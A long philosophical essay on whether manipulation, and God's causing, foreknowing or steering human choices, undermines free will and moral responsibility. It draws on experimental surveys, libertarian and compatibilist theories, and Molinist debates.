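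Björnsson also compared statistical models that put the judgements in different causal orders. Models in which beliefs about Bill's deep self lead people to deny his freedom fitted the answers much worse than models in which the influence runs the other way. In the two models he examined most closely, over 70% of the effect on judgements of responsibility was independent of the beliefs that Sripada's explanation relies on. Much of it (49% in one model and 78% in the other) depended on whether people thought something outside Bill's control ultimately explained the killing. On his account, people notice that Dr Z is behind the killing, think Bill less free as a result, and so become more willing to say that the killing wasn't really him.

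This would explain a puzzling result in Sripada's data. The extra paragraph reduced average agreement with the statements about missing information from 63% to 30%. Agreement with the deep-self statements fell only from 38% to 32%, even though the paragraph also described the killing as fitting Bill's core values. People who agreed with those statements because they thought Bill was unfree would have had little reason to change their minds.

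If Björnsson is right, many people implicitly accept something like the libertarian requirement that a free agent be the ultimate source of her actions. They should also doubt that Ana deserves full credit in role D, since God's choice of laws and first state ultimately explains why she returns the wallet. But Björnsson admits that people may be sensitive to other compatibilist conditions that he did not measure, such as a normal upbringing or the absence of a manipulator. His new statement may not separate these possibilities. The obvious factor outside Bill's control is Dr Z, so someone who objects only to control by another person would also agree with the statement.

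The evidence about causal order is also indirect, since each participant gave all these answers in one sitting. Björnsson reanalysed Sripada's published data and found that models that put deep-self judgements first did better, as Sripada thought. But the best models also included a direct effect of manipulation, which Sripada had denied.

Most of Björnsson's participants did not absolve Bill of all responsibility. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of his freedom, responsibility and desert of punishment fell from 6.6 without manipulation to 5.1 with it, still above the midpoint. But the proportion of people whose answers averaged at least "agree" fell from 92% to 36%. These figures fit Todd's suggestion that manipulation makes people somewhat less blameworthy better than they fit Pereboom's claim that Plum is not responsible.

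### What the manipulator intends

Changing one feature of a story at a time shows more directly what people are reacting to. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw varied the manipulator's intention. In their main story, a government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores. Hungry workers hear on the government news channel that a nearby village has food to spare, and they raid it and kill innocent people. In one version the government caused the shortage to provoke such an attack, and in the other it caused the shortage by accident. The workers' situation is the same in both versions, and they know nothing about any plan. Yet the 78 participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the attack (an average of 4.35 out of 7) than when it had not (5.32).

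In a study with 334 people, the scenario involved a government that wanted workers to attack a particular village. The workers attacked that village in one version and a different village in the other. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the intended village (3.89 versus 4.27), but blamed the government equally in both versions.

Sartorio's comparison with a firing squad suggests that the workers seem less to blame because the government takes a share of the blame. Phillips and Shaw tested this idea with four stories, first on 189 people and then on 405. How far people thought the manipulator had *made* the other person act accounted for the reduction in blame, but how wrongly they thought the manipulator had acted did not. A further study, with 300 people, ruled out the possibility that participants simply thought the workers were under more pressure when somebody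 had planned their situation.

These results, and an earlier study by Adam Feltz, suggest that ordinary people agree with Waller about the manipulator's intention. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) report in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* that Feltz found people judged Plum differently in each of Pereboom's four cases, and excused him less for a brain tumour than for an intentional manipulator. So people may not share Pereboom's view that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next.

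### The pill in the coffee

Murray and Lombrozo argue that a manipulator's intentions affect people's judgments less than the method of manipulation does. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using six stories. In one, a tourist on top of a skyscraper wants to kill Cedric, who is eating breakfast below, and drops a pill into the coffee of a businessman at the next table. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he knocks the table over on purpose, and Cedric dies. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman does the same because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. Murray and Lombrozo combined each person's ratings of the businessman's freedom, responsibility, blame and causal role into one score, which averaged 5.74 out of 7 with the pigeon and 3.52 with the tourist.

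The other experiments added the differences between the two versions one at a time. The businessman's score did not change significantly when the tourist rather than a pigeon dropped the nut, when the tourist dropped it on purpose, or when he foresaw that the businessman would jump up. The score fell from 4.93 to 4.53 when the tourist also intended the businessman to jump up. When the businessman meant to kill Cedric, his score fell from 5.44 to 4.87 if the tourist wanted Cedric dead too. The score dropped much more, from 5.42 to 3.63, when the murderous tourist used the drug instead of the nut.

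In several experiments, people also held the tourist less responsible if the businessman intended Cedric's death, even though the businessman formed that intention afterwards and could not have influenced the tourist. Murray and Lombrozo conclude that part of the effect in earlier studies may come from two people wanting the same thing rather than from one controlling the other. Only the drug reduced the businessman's responsibility much more than the businessman's intentions reduced the tourist's responsibility.

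They argue from this that the manipulation argument fails, because people judge the victim unfree only when the manipulator bypasses his reasoning, as the drug does, and determinism by itself does not bypass anyone's reasoning. This supports the soft-line reply for Sally, and for Pharaoh if God hardened his heart in a similar way. It also supports the hard-line reply for role D, where Ana's thoughts and sympathies work normally.

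Another possible explanation of the drop is that participants assumed the drug left the businessman no choice, while the splash of hot coffee left him able to refrain from killing. They would then have been responding to the loss of alternatives, as a libertarian would. To rule this out, the experimenters would need to compare the drug with a story in which participants understand that ordinary causes make the killing equally inevitable.

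### A God who knows beforehand

In all these stories the manipulators are human. Lim, Nichols and Wagoner (2025), in *The presumption of compatibilism*, asked people about God's knowledge rather than his control. Nelson Pike argued in 1965 that if God has always believed that Paul will not mow his lawn on Saturday, and God cannot be mistaken, then Paul cannot mow it that day, because nobody can now change what God believed in the past. The researchers examined whether people without philosophical training see a conflict between such foreknowledge and free will. They use "compatibilism" for the view that free will is compatible with God's knowing everything in advance, rather than with determinism.

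Lim and colleagues gave three stories to 154 people in the United States, 141 in India and 338 in South Korea, changing the names to suit each country, and analysed the answers of those who passed the comprehension questions. In one story, Chris's father dies of a heart attack at eleven at night. Chris wakes at three, unaware of the death, and wonders whether to pray for him. God, who is never wrong, already knew that Chris would not pray, and would have prevented the death if he had known that Chris would. In all three countries people tended to agree that Chris would freely choose not to pray, with averages between 4.3 and 4.7 on a six-point scale. About nine in ten agreed that Chris was able to pray, and those people also tended to agree that if he prayed, his father would not have died four hours earlier. In South Korea, non-religious participants saw less conflict in this story than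 Christians did.

Many people therefore seem willing to think that part of the past depends on what someone is about to do. But the story encourages this answer, since participants read that God knew "because of the choice Chris is going to make". That makes God's knowledge depend on Chris, as it does on Molina's view. A theological determinist believes instead that Chris will not pray because God has decreed it. God also does not try to influence Chris's choice in the story, so the results don't show what people would say about role C, D or E.

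No experiment has tested divine manipulation itself, but Visala infers from the studies of human manipulators that most people would blame Pharaoh less if God interfered directly in his decision. The theological determinist Guillaume Bignon replies to such worries that God is unlike Diana, because God does not meddle with anyone's genes or circumstances but simply creates a world in which people act for their own reasons. Visala doubts that this would reassure everyone. If Björnsson is right, God may still look like a manipulator, even to people who have heard the official theological explanation. But people might react differently to God than to Dr Z because they trust God's purposes, and this would need testing. Cases like Ana's would also need testing, because the manipulation experiments are about wrongdoing, and people may be less ready to withhold credit for good actions than to excuse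 bad ones.

### From what people think to what is true

Even if every participant agreed that God's interference excused Pharaoh, they could all be wrong, as whole societies have been about who deserves punishment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a traditional argument that no moral "ought" follows from a psychological "is". Whether Bill deserves blame is a moral question, and a survey measures only what people think he deserves.

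The same article also describes how psychology can matter by showing that some of our judgements are unreliable. Sripada's result would help compatibilists in this way. If people excuse Bill only because they imagine that he is ignorant or that his real self abhors killing, their reaction is not evidence about Plum, who has neither excuse. If Björnsson's result is sound, compatibilists cannot dismiss the reaction on these grounds and would need another reason to distrust it, such as Cyr's claim that it comes from confusion about constitutive luck.

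An incompatibilist could argue on general grounds, without relying on intuitions, that nobody in a deterministic world is free. But Sripada points out that such arguments apply equally to everyone, manipulated or not, so the manipulator would no longer add anything to the case for incompatibilism.

Lim and his co-authors treat common sense as a starting point that a good argument can overturn, so they take their surveys to show only which side has to supply the argument. Even this assumes that people share a settled view. But Samuel Murray, commenting on the Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, reports that he, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis have found that people tend to give inconsistent answers about determinism. According to *Experimenting with philosophy of religion*, early work also found that intuitions about moral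 responsibility differ between demographic groups. Philosophers are not obviously better judges, since, as Björnsson says, compatibilists and incompatibilists may each attend to the details of a story that suit their theory.

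## Can God cause a choice that is free in the libertarian sense?

Libertarians think Ana's decision cannot be directly free if God or nature determines it. This seems to rule out roles D and E, since God guarantees the decision in both. But some philosophers argue that a choice God causes could still be free in the libertarian sense, or so close to it that nothing important would be missing. Whether they are right depends on what libertarians want from a free choice besides its being undetermined.

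### What an undetermined choice needs

Critics object that if nothing before Ana's decision settles which way it will go, the outcome is a matter of luck. Two Anas could have the same past and the same thoughts on the park bench, and one could return the wallet while the other kept it. According to Balaguer's *Libertarianism* (2023), libertarians developed their different accounts mostly to answer this objection.

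Event-causal libertarians believe that events in the agent, such as Ana's pity for the owner, cause her decision without making it certain. Robert Kane, the best known of them, thinks that a person who feels torn is trying to make both choices at once. Because the efforts conflict, either might fail, but whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do. Agent-causal libertarians believe that Ana herself causes the decision, and that this can't be reduced to events inside her causing it. Non-causal libertarians believe that free decisions have no cause. Hugh McCann, who compared God to a novelist, thought that free decisions have no ordinary cause but that God creates each one along with the person making it.

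Balaguer points out that indeterminism alone does not make anyone free. If Martians ran all of someone's decisions by remote control, she would not be free even if chance affected how their signals reached her. A choice is free only if its openness also contributes to the agent's control. He imagines a person whose desires produce the matching decision with a probability of at least 0.9999999. Her decisions are undetermined and recognisably her own, but they are her own despite the indeterminism, not because of it. Libertarians want more than this, so a God in role B could not satisfy them by making Ana so honest that she would keep only one wallet in ten million.

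### Control that nobody feels

Libertarians also disagree about whether freedom depends on being able to do otherwise or on being the source of what one does. They respond differently to Frankfurt's case of Jones, who shoots Smith and could not have avoided doing so. A libertarian who insists on alternatives must either identify one that Jones still has or deny that he is responsible. A source incompatibilist, who thinks determinism threatens freedom because it puts the source of our actions outside us, can agree that Jones is responsible, provided that nothing determined his own reasoning.

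Kane cares about the source largely because people can be controlled without noticing it. Ordinary control works against a person's will, through threats, locks or irresistible cravings, and she feels it. In what Kane calls covert non-constraining control, the controllers make people want whatever the controllers have planned. His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a community whose members can do anything they like, because its planners have conditioned them since childhood to like only what they can have. They face no threats and have no cravings to fight, but Kane thinks they lack free will because their purposes come from the planners. Their feeling of freedom is no evidence against this, since the planners have removed anything they would have felt as a constraint.

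Kane's condition of ultimate responsibility explains what the members lack. Wessling and Turner (2023), in *W. Matthews Grant’s Dual Sources Account and Ultimate Responsibility*, quote it in full. In simpler words, an agent is ultimately responsible for an action only if both of the following are true:

- Something she voluntarily did, and could voluntarily have done otherwise, was or helped to cause the action and made a difference to whether it happened.
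- She is responsible for anything that was a sufficient ground, cause or explanation of it.

The members of Walden Two fail Kane's condition because they are not responsible for the conditioning that determines what they do. In role D, Ana fails it too, because she is not responsible for the laws and first state of the world. In a later statement, Kane lists "the foreordaining acts of God" with fate and the laws of nature as outside sources that free will excludes.

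### Bishop's intervention strategy

Kane excludes only outside sources that are *sufficient* for an action, so God could still influence Ana in other ways. Bishop (1993), in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defence*, distinguishes an agent's starting mental states from the step between those states and her action, which normally runs through her own reasoning. He argues that libertarians need only the step to be undetermined. His reason, which Cyr also uses, is that nobody's first free choice comes from a character she chose. If Bishop is right, God could fix Ana's starting mental states without removing her freedom.

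Some libertarians would object that if a powerful neurophysiologist fixed someone's starting states, that person would not act freely. Bishop thinks this reaction must be mistaken for the same reason. Kane's condition supports him, because if Ana's starting states leave her decision open, they are not sufficient for it, so she can be responsible for the decision without being responsible for them.

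Bishop then describes how God might use this freedom to prevent all wrongdoing. When someone faces her first moral choice, God gives her reasoning powers and starting states that make the right act as probable as possible, while leaving her able to feel temptation and give in to it. He does not make her so certain of his commands and of the torments of hell that fear would coerce her. He intervenes only if she is going to do wrong despite all this, in which case he directly causes the right act. He repeats this for every later choice and every other person, so nobody ever does wrong.

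To intervene only when needed, God must know what the agent would otherwise do, which requires middle knowledge. Bishop thinks God may have such knowledge. If God lacks it, he could cause the right act every time as a precaution.

In Bishop's strategy, God causes only the act that the person's own reasons already favour, and does not implant a strange desire at the last moment. Bishop contrasts this with Martin Davies's example of a kleptomaniac who knows that a store detective is nearby and has his own reasons not to steal, but feels an overpowering urge to steal.

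When God does not need to step in, he is like Black in Frankfurt's example. Bishop concludes that Ana then acts freely even by libertarian standards. A source incompatibilist can agree, but a libertarian who thinks freedom requires alternatives may not, because Ana could not have kept the wallet. If she had been about to keep it, God would have stopped her.

### Free and free*

Now suppose God does step in. Ana has judged that she ought to return the wallet, and this judgement gives her a 99% chance of forming the intention to return it. This is the one case in a hundred in which the intention would not otherwise follow, and God causes the intention. Bishop considers whether her judgement might still count as its cause, since it made the intention very likely and the intention followed. But he concedes that this is not enough. God caused the intention, so she did not return the wallet freely.

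Bishop calls Ana's action free* instead. A free* action is like a free one on an event-causal account, except that God himself brings about the next state at one or more undetermined steps. God may do this only if the earlier state made the next one highly probable and reasonable, and no other natural cause produced it. Bishop describes the act as a perfect dummy for the missing causal link. Nobody inside the world could detect God's act. Ana would still have reasoned her way to the right conclusion and acted on it. If freedom is the ability to act on one's own best reasons, Bishop asks, how could God have damaged that ability by making sure it worked?

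Bishop argues that God could have had a world without moral evil in which every right act was either free or free*. A defender of the free will defence would then have to say that God permits all the murders and thefts in history for the sake of the difference in value between free and free* acts. Bishop finds this difference far too small to justify so much evil.

One reason to think it is larger comes from Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who carries out a patient's intention for him. If God does the same for Ana, she may not have performed an action at all, just as the patient has not moved his own arm. Bishop replies to such worries that a second agent sometimes repairs a person's control rather than subverting it. Buckareff's surgeon, who replaces damaged brain tissue, is an example. But Ana's brain is undamaged. On a libertarian view, she has the power to choose either way,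 and that power is working normally when she is about to keep the wallet. God would be repairing it only if its sole purpose were to produce right acts.

Balaguer's nearly determined person also creates a difficulty for Bishop. If God raises the probability of right action to 0.9999999, he will hardly ever have to intervene, but the openness of Ana's choices will hardly matter. If he leaves her evenly torn, he will have to intervene about half the time, and her action will not even be free*, because her starting states will not have made the right act highly probable. Bishop could answer that God might leave her torn over matters with no moral importance, such as whether to have eggs or cereal for breakfast, which is Balaguer's example. Ana would then be free in the libertarian sense as Balaguer defines it, since he requires only that at least some of a person's decisions be of the right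 kind. But a free will defender wants people to have this freedom when they choose between right and wrong.

### The agent-causal reply

Bishop thinks libertarians can resist his argument only by giving up the event-causal account. They can say that a free act requires the agent to bring something about, and that this involves more than her mental states leading to her behaviour. On one version he describes, Ana has to bring about a judgement, then an intention, then the movement of her body. If God brings about the intention, she does not, and a free* act lacks what made free acts valuable.

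Bishop's answer depends on what theists think people are made of. He argues that if people are wholly physical, a person's bringing something about must consist in a series of physical states and events. He infers that it can be described in event-causal terms, so the theist cannot appeal to an irreducible power of the agent. This inference needs further argument. Timothy O'Connor, an agent-causal libertarian, thinks that a being composed entirely of physical parts can have causal powers that do not reduce to those of its parts. O'Connor may be wrong, but a theist can consistently believe that God made wholly physical creatures and gave them such a power.

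If instead people act on the physical world from outside it, Bishop thinks agent-causation becomes too mysterious for anyone to be sure that God and Ana cannot both cause the same event. We have the intuition that two human agents cannot both directly cause the same event. If Ana obeys a friend who tells her to return the wallet, for example, her friend causes her movements only indirectly. Bishop sees no reason to extend this intuition to an all-powerful creator. Even a non-physical person is a creature, so God has to supply whatever her agency consists in. He could then produce exactly the states that occur when she acts freely. Bishop calls such an action free**, and asks again why the difference between a free action and a free** one should be worth so much evil.

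An agent-causal libertarian can reply that it matters who produced those states, not what they are like. A forged signature can match the real one in every stroke, yet it doesn't commit the person named to anything. The reply shows that two acts can match in every detail and still differ in something that bears on responsibility. It does not show that God should value Ana's real choice above the life of someone she might murder. Bishop eventually tries to justify God by appealing to another good, love that nobody has contrived.

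### Two causes of one choice

Bishop suggests in passing that God and a human being might both directly cause the same action, and W. Matthews Grant has built a theory on this idea. Many traditional theists believe that nothing apart from God could exist even for a moment unless he caused it. Since this includes decisions, they think he causes every decision, even the free ones.

Some theologians try to remove the apparent conflict by denying that God is one cause among others. Kathryn Tanner argues that he brings about our choices without intervening in the created order, so that we can still be free in a strong libertarian sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dilemma that Thomas Tracy raised for this approach. If God's causing is nothing like ordinary causing, we have no idea what it means to say that he causes our choices, but if it is something like ordinary causing,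 the usual arguments about determinism apply.

Grant tries to escape the dilemma by describing what God's causing consists in. Something determines Ana's decision only if it is prior to the decision and logically sufficient for it. Grant counts a thing as prior if the decision depends on it or if it explains the decision, even if it does not come earlier in time, so placing God outside time is not enough to escape the dilemma. On the usual picture, God forms an intention that Ana return the wallet. That intention explains her decision and, since God is all-powerful, guarantees it. Grant agrees that such an intention would make her unfree.

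But he denies that God has any such inner state. Like Thomas Aquinas and others, he thinks God is perfectly simple, without parts or states that could have been different. On this view, for God to will something is just for him to cause it for a reason when he could have done otherwise, and his causing it consists of the thing and its dependence on him. Kittle (2020), in *W. Matthews Grant, Free Will and God's Universal Causality*, draws the strange implication that God's decision to create Kittle's bicycle consists partly of the bicycle.

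If Grant is right, nothing determines Ana's decision, because nothing prior to it guarantees it. God and his reasons are prior to the decision but do not guarantee it, because he could have caused a different one. God's causing the decision guarantees it but is not prior to it, because the decision is part of what his causing consists in. Ana could therefore have kept the wallet with everything prior to her decision the same, and God would then have been causing her to keep it. God gets every detail he wants, and Ana acts voluntarily with a real alternative. Grant thinks she can meet even Kane's conditions for ultimate responsibility. This resembles role E, except that Ana also causes the decision herself.

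Kittle doubts that two agents can each cause the whole of one event. In Grant's example, a fire heats some water, and God directly causes the heat, the fire, and the fire's heating the water. Ordinarily, two agents bring about the same thing either by one acting through the other or by each contributing to a joint effect. Grant cannot accept either option, because he thinks that God causes the heat directly and that neither cause is partial. He answers that his opponents picture causing as supplying a limited quantity of something, so that God leaves nothing for the fire to supply, and that we have little reason to accept this picture. Kittle replies that his objection does not depend on this picture. He finds it even harder to see how one human decision could be a basic action of two agents, one of them God, than how God and the fire could each cause the heat.

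Wessling and Turner accept for the sake of argument that both God and Ana cause her decision, but argue that God's causing is prior. God causes Ana's decision, but she does not cause his causing it, so the explanation runs in only one direction. They illustrate this with identical twins, Tomax and Xamot, who are linked so that whenever Tomax forms an intention to dance a jig, he simultaneously and directly causes Xamot to form one too. Tomax does this while Xamot is at a funeral. Xamot also causes his own intention, but few people would blame him for the dance.

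Grant could point out that Tomax has an intention of his own, which is the sort of inner state that God lacks on Grant's account. But it is hard to believe that this is why we excuse Xamot. If Tomax caused the dance without forming any intention about himself, Xamot would be no more to blame, since he still could not have stayed still while his brother was causing him to dance. Grant will say that Xamot could have refrained, in which case Tomax would not have been causing him to dance. This is true in the sense that Grant needs, but it gives Xamot little control, since he has no influence over what Tomax does.

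Wessling and Turner also argue that Grant uses Kane's idea of responsibility too loosely. On the loose reading, they say, they would be responsible for the necessary truth that in any world exactly like ours they write their paper. This does not seem right, because Kane requires the agent to make a difference to what she is responsible for, and nobody makes a difference to a necessary truth. They propose adding that the sufficient explanation of the action must originate in something identical to the agent. Grant can fairly object that this rules out a second source by definition.

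Their better example is a father who has promised himself to withhold a new car from his son if the boy sneaks out at night to serenade. The son sneaks out, but it was not up to him that doing so would give his father a decisive reason to withhold the car. In the same way, Ana may give God a reason to cause her decision, but whether God acts on it is up to God. Grant himself insists that God could have done otherwise. If God's causing her decision explains it, Ana is not responsible for that explanation, and she fails Kane's condition.

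Kittle expects many incompatibilists to see Grant's view as theological determinism joined to the belief that natural determinism would destroy freedom. *Freedom, even if God decrees it* (2022) may help their case. It defends two classical theories of grace on which God causes human acts through a decree, and argues that they are libertarian in the same sense as Grant's. If so, Grant gains little by removing the decree, and his opponents can conclude that his sense of "libertarian" is too weak. Grant argues that if he is right, the free will defence fails, since God could have caused free people to choose differently. He also holds that when someone sins, God causes the act but not the sin, because the sin is only the act's failure to meet a moral standard.

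### Choices settled by an earlier self

Kane accepts derivative freedom and explains it through his condition of ultimate responsibility. If Ana's honesty is a sufficient ground for her decision to return the wallet, she is ultimately responsible for the decision only if she became honest through earlier free choices. Some of those choices may also have had sufficient grounds, but since she has not been alive forever, the series must go back to choices that nothing settled. Kane calls these self-forming actions. He says that Luther may have been unable to do anything else when he took his stand, and still have been responsible because of the struggles that had made him such a man.

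Derivative freedom of this kind has limits. If Ana's character would have been the same whatever she had chosen, her earlier choices did not form it. Many philosophers also require that she could have foreseen roughly how those choices would shape her character. A child who returns a lost toy to please her father does not know that she is starting to make theft unthinkable for herself.

McAllister (2026), in *An offer we can't refuse*, argues that God could use derivative freedom to guarantee that everyone freely accepts salvation. He assumes source incompatibilism, on which a determined choice can be free if the agent freely shaped enough of the character that determines it. In his account, God places those who reject him in a hell meant to reform them. At each stage they can repent by an undetermined choice. If they keep rebelling, they eventually make themselves so miserable that they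 determine themselves to repent. Their repentance is then certain, but it is free because their own free choices led to it. God does not have to cause it as he causes Ana's decision in role E.

Earlier writers had also argued that God could win everyone over in the end. Talbott, in *Freedom, Damnation, and the Power to Sin with Impunity*, finds it incoherent that anyone could freely embrace hell forever. Reitan (2007), in *A Guarantee of Universal Salvation*, argued that salvation can be certain even if it takes a series of undetermined choices. For example, if a person has a 1% chance of repenting on each occasion, the chance that she refuses a thousand times in a row is about 1 in 23,000, and it approaches zero as the occasions continue. But this depends on her remaining open to repentance. If her chance of repenting starts at a half and halves with each refusal, she has about a 29% chance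 of refusing forever.

Defenders of the traditional doctrine of hell rely on this sort of hardening. They think the damned have freely formed vices that make repentance psychologically impossible, so their endless refusal is derivatively free. Robert Hartman replies that God could and would change their characters, directly or indirectly, to give them new motives and make them free once more to repent. This is mid-life manipulation, but it restores a choice without settling it, as Albo's God does in strengthening Pharaoh. McAllister's proposal does not require God to reopen the choice, because he expects continued rebellion to lead to repentance by itself.

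Albo would have objected to McAllister that repentance under torment is worth no more than Pharaoh's submission under the plagues. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how the misery leads to repentance. We do not usually think that a man was coerced if he gives up drinking because it has ruined his life, since he has learned something true about drinking. If the damned learn from their misery what rebellion against God is like, their repentance may be just as sincere. If they repent only to make the pain stop, they are giving in to a threat. It also matters that God designed hell so that rebellion would have this effect, whereas nobody designs alcohol to bring drinkers to their senses.

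The source of the repentance raises a further difficulty. If Ana had kept the first few things she found, she might have become a thief, so her later honesty depends on what she chose. In McAllister's hell, people's choices affect when they repent and how much they suffer first, but not whether they repent. Kane requires an agent's earlier free act to have made a difference to whether the later event occurs. One can say that it did if the event is this particular repentance, on this day and after this much misery. But if the event is just that they accept God's offer, every path they could have taken leads to it. Source incompatibilists may not see this as a problem, since many of them think that Jones is responsible for a shooting he could not have avoided. But they still have to decide whether people have played a large enough part in freely forming their characters when God has ensured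 what they will eventually do.

Even if the argument succeeds, God could not prevent all wrongdoing this way. The damned have to rebel freely before their misery can determine anything, and a child's first free choice cannot derive its freedom from earlier choices, because she has made none. God might in this way guarantee that Ana will one day repent of stealing a wallet, but not that she will never steal one.

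## Can God steer a libertarian choice without causing it?

God might influence Ana's decision without causing it, by making her honest enough that she would probably return the wallet (role B) or by choosing the time at which she finds it (role C).

### How far good odds go

Suppose God makes Ana so honest that she has a 99.9% chance of doing right whenever she is tempted. If she faces a thousand temptations and her choices are independent, the chance that she does right every time is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. More generally, if each choice has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that n independent choices all go right is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), where pn is the expected number of wrong choices. Over ten thousand temptations, Ana would do wrong ten times on average, and her chance of never doing wrong is about 1 in 22,000.

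God could make her more reliable, but some risk would always remain. For a 99% chance that a million choices all go right, her error rate would have to be about one in a hundred million. Balaguer's nearly determined person, who fails about once in ten million decisions, would have only a 90% chance. If eight billion people each make a thousand moral choices, a 99% chance that nobody does wrong requires an error rate of about one in eight hundred trillion.

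Real choices are probably not independent, since doing right once may make it easier to do right again. Suppose Ana's risk of doing wrong starts at one in a thousand and halves after each right choice. She then has about a 99.8% chance of never doing wrong, however long she lives. But each new person starts at the original risk, so among a thousand people like her, the chance that nobody ever does wrong is about 14%.

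Open theists, who believe that God cannot know for certain what people will freely do, think he governs the world in roughly this way, by giving people good influences and placing them where they are likely to choose well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* reports an objection from Thomas Flint, a contemporary defender of Molina. God's plans often depend on several people's free choices, so the chance that a plan succeeds is the product of the chances of those choices. If a plan needs ten people to cooperate and each has a 90% chance of doing so, it has about a 35% chance of success.

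Libertarians who hold the traditional Christian belief that sin is inevitable may find the arithmetic more welcome. Critics sometimes say that libertarians cannot explain this inevitability unless they accept middle knowledge, but according to *The Inevitability of Sin*, it is unclear whether the objection succeeds. If every choice carries a small risk of sin, nobody has to sin on any particular occasion, but almost everybody will sin at some point.

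### Choosing the situation

If God has middle knowledge and knows that Ana would return the wallet on the quiet morning, he can be certain of the result even if she would be evenly torn. Other people's free choices also affect her situation, since she can find the wallet only if its owner has sat on that bench. God also knows what the owner would freely do, so he can arrange that too.

According to Bergmann's *Modest Molinism* (2024), God can bring about any free act that a person would perform in some situation he could put her in, and no other free acts ever occur. Bergmann calls the truths about what people would freely do "the hand that God was dealt". Flint therefore distinguishes possible worlds from feasible ones. A world in which Ana returns the wallet on the evening her rent is due is possible because she could return it then, but it is not feasible if she would in fact keep it.

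Besides Adams's doubt that there are such truths, the Stanford Encyclopedia article raises the problem of how God could know them before creating anything. He could not learn them by reasoning alone, because they could have been false. He also could not learn them by watching what people do, because he would then already be seeing the world he was going to create, and the knowledge would come too late to guide his choice.

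### Dust before the Big Bang

Even if God has middle knowledge, using it to get people to do what he wants looks like manipulation. William Hasker has objected that this would take away people's freedom, and Nick Trakakis that it would at least diminish it. Dean Zimmerman developed the objection into an argument that Bergmann sets out in detail.

Zimmerman starts from the Molinist belief that nothing about Ana or her surroundings makes it true that she would return the wallet. If so, he argues, the truth about what she would do could vary with things that seem to have nothing to do with her. His favourite example is a pattern of dust specks in a space-time before the Big Bang. Perhaps Ana would freely return the wallet if the specks lay in one pattern and freely keep it if they lay in another, with her character, her thoughts and the park exactly the same. God could then control what she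 does by rearranging the dust.

Zimmerman next argues that Molinists must allow that God might have this control over every possible action of every possible person. He thinks they can hardly deny it if they accept Alvin Plantinga's suggestion that every possible person might do some wrong in any world God could make. Zimmerman calls worlds in which God has such control "voodoo worlds", and he finds it incredible that anyone in them could be free. He is tempted to say that being free means, in part, not being under someone else's complete control, but admits, "I do not see how to prove this."

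Bergmann answers the part of the argument about dust by adding the requirement that God cannot steer a free choice by changing things that have no effect on the person's mental states. A Molinist can consistently accept this, but if nothing grounds the truths about what Ana would do, it is hard to explain why they should always conform to the requirement. It also does not prevent control by other trivial means. Ana sees the colour of the wallet, so perhaps God could get her to return the wallet by making sure it was green. Bergmann accepts that the objection from complete control does not depend on the dust.

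He gives Flint's reply to that objection, which is that Zimmerman has told stories but has not shown that complete control of this kind is incompatible with freedom. Molinists also think that Ana has a power over the truths about her that God lacks. Suppose it is true that she would return the wallet if she found it in the morning, and she does find it then and returns it. Since she acts freely, she could have kept it, and if she had, it would have been false that she would return it.

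Zimmerman and Bergmann agree that complete control over everyone, as in a "voodoo world", is no worse for freedom than the control all Molinists attribute to God. In their example, from the Gospel of Luke, Jesus tells his disciples to fetch a donkey and what to say to its owner, apparently knowing that the man will then give it up. Zimmerman says that if people in a voodoo world are not free, the donkey's owner is not free either. Bergmann thinks the owner is free, and concludes that people in a voodoo world would be too.

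Bergmann also argues that the word "manipulation" suggests bad motives that a perfectly good God would not have. Parents sometimes rightly steer their children's free behaviour, and God's relationship to his creatures may entitle him to more control than a parent. He thinks open theists should find this easy to accept, because their God knows people's weaknesses and histories better than any con artist and would lovingly use this knowledge for their good. This is a reasonable defence of God's motives, but Zimmerman's main complaint is about freedom. Ana can surprise the open theist's God, however skilful he is, whereas a God with middle knowledge would never have let her face a choice in which she would upset his plans.

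### Does the truth about Ana explain what she does?

Climenhaga and Rubio (2021), in *Molinism*, do more to supply the argument that Flint asked for, developing an idea close to one in Adams's *An Anti-Molinist Argument* (1991). Their example is Eve, who sins when a serpent tempts her. On Molina's view, God relies on the truth that she would sin if a serpent tempted her when he decides what to create, and his decision leads to her meeting the serpent. So the truth and God's decision both come before her sin in the order of explanation, and together they guarantee it. Climenhaga and Rubio argue that when earlier facts guarantee a later one, there must be some explanation of the connection. They conclude that, because the sin cannot explain the earlier facts, those facts fully explain the sin, perhaps together with whatever explains them.

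The same holds for everything Eve did earlier that influenced whether she would sin. Climenhaga and Rubio conclude that she did not sin freely, because a libertarian should not count an action as free if some set of facts fully explains both the action and everything the agent did that influenced it. Flint's point about Ana's power over the truth does not answer their argument, which concerns what explains an action, not what the agent could have done. They do not object to divine foreknowledge itself. God could know that Eve will sin, but that knowledge would depend on her sin, so he could not use it to decide whether to let the serpent near her.

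A Molinist can reply that the truth about what Eve would do merely describes her and has no influence on her. This is plausible for ordinary descriptions, which depend on what they describe, but God has to use the truth about Eve before she exists. The Molinist therefore has to say that God can base his plans on this truth even though it doesn't help explain the actions that result from them. This is hard to believe when his plans succeed only because the truth is what it is.

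### Is a Molinist God less involved in sin?

Theological determinists have used the worry about control to defend their own view. In *Theological Compatibilism*, Helm (2009) replies to secular compatibilists such as Antony Flew, who charged that theistic compatibilism makes God the author of sin. Helm appeals to their own belief that determinism preserves human responsibility. Against libertarians, he argues that their God is just as deeply involved in sin, since God created and sustained Hitler, "infallibly knowing that Auschwitz would follow", and could have stopped him at any time.

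In a post for the Evangelical Philosophical Society (2010), a compatibilist compares the view that God causes someone to do evil to bring about a greater good with the view that God knowingly intends and permits someone to do evil for the same good. If the wrongdoer is responsible on both views, the author sees no moral difference between them and challenges libertarians to find one. Keathley (2018), in *Molinist Gunslingers Redux*, replies to Greg Welty's similar charge that Molinists are no better placed than Calvinists to explain God's relationship to sin. Calvinists are Protestants whose theologians have often been theological determinists.

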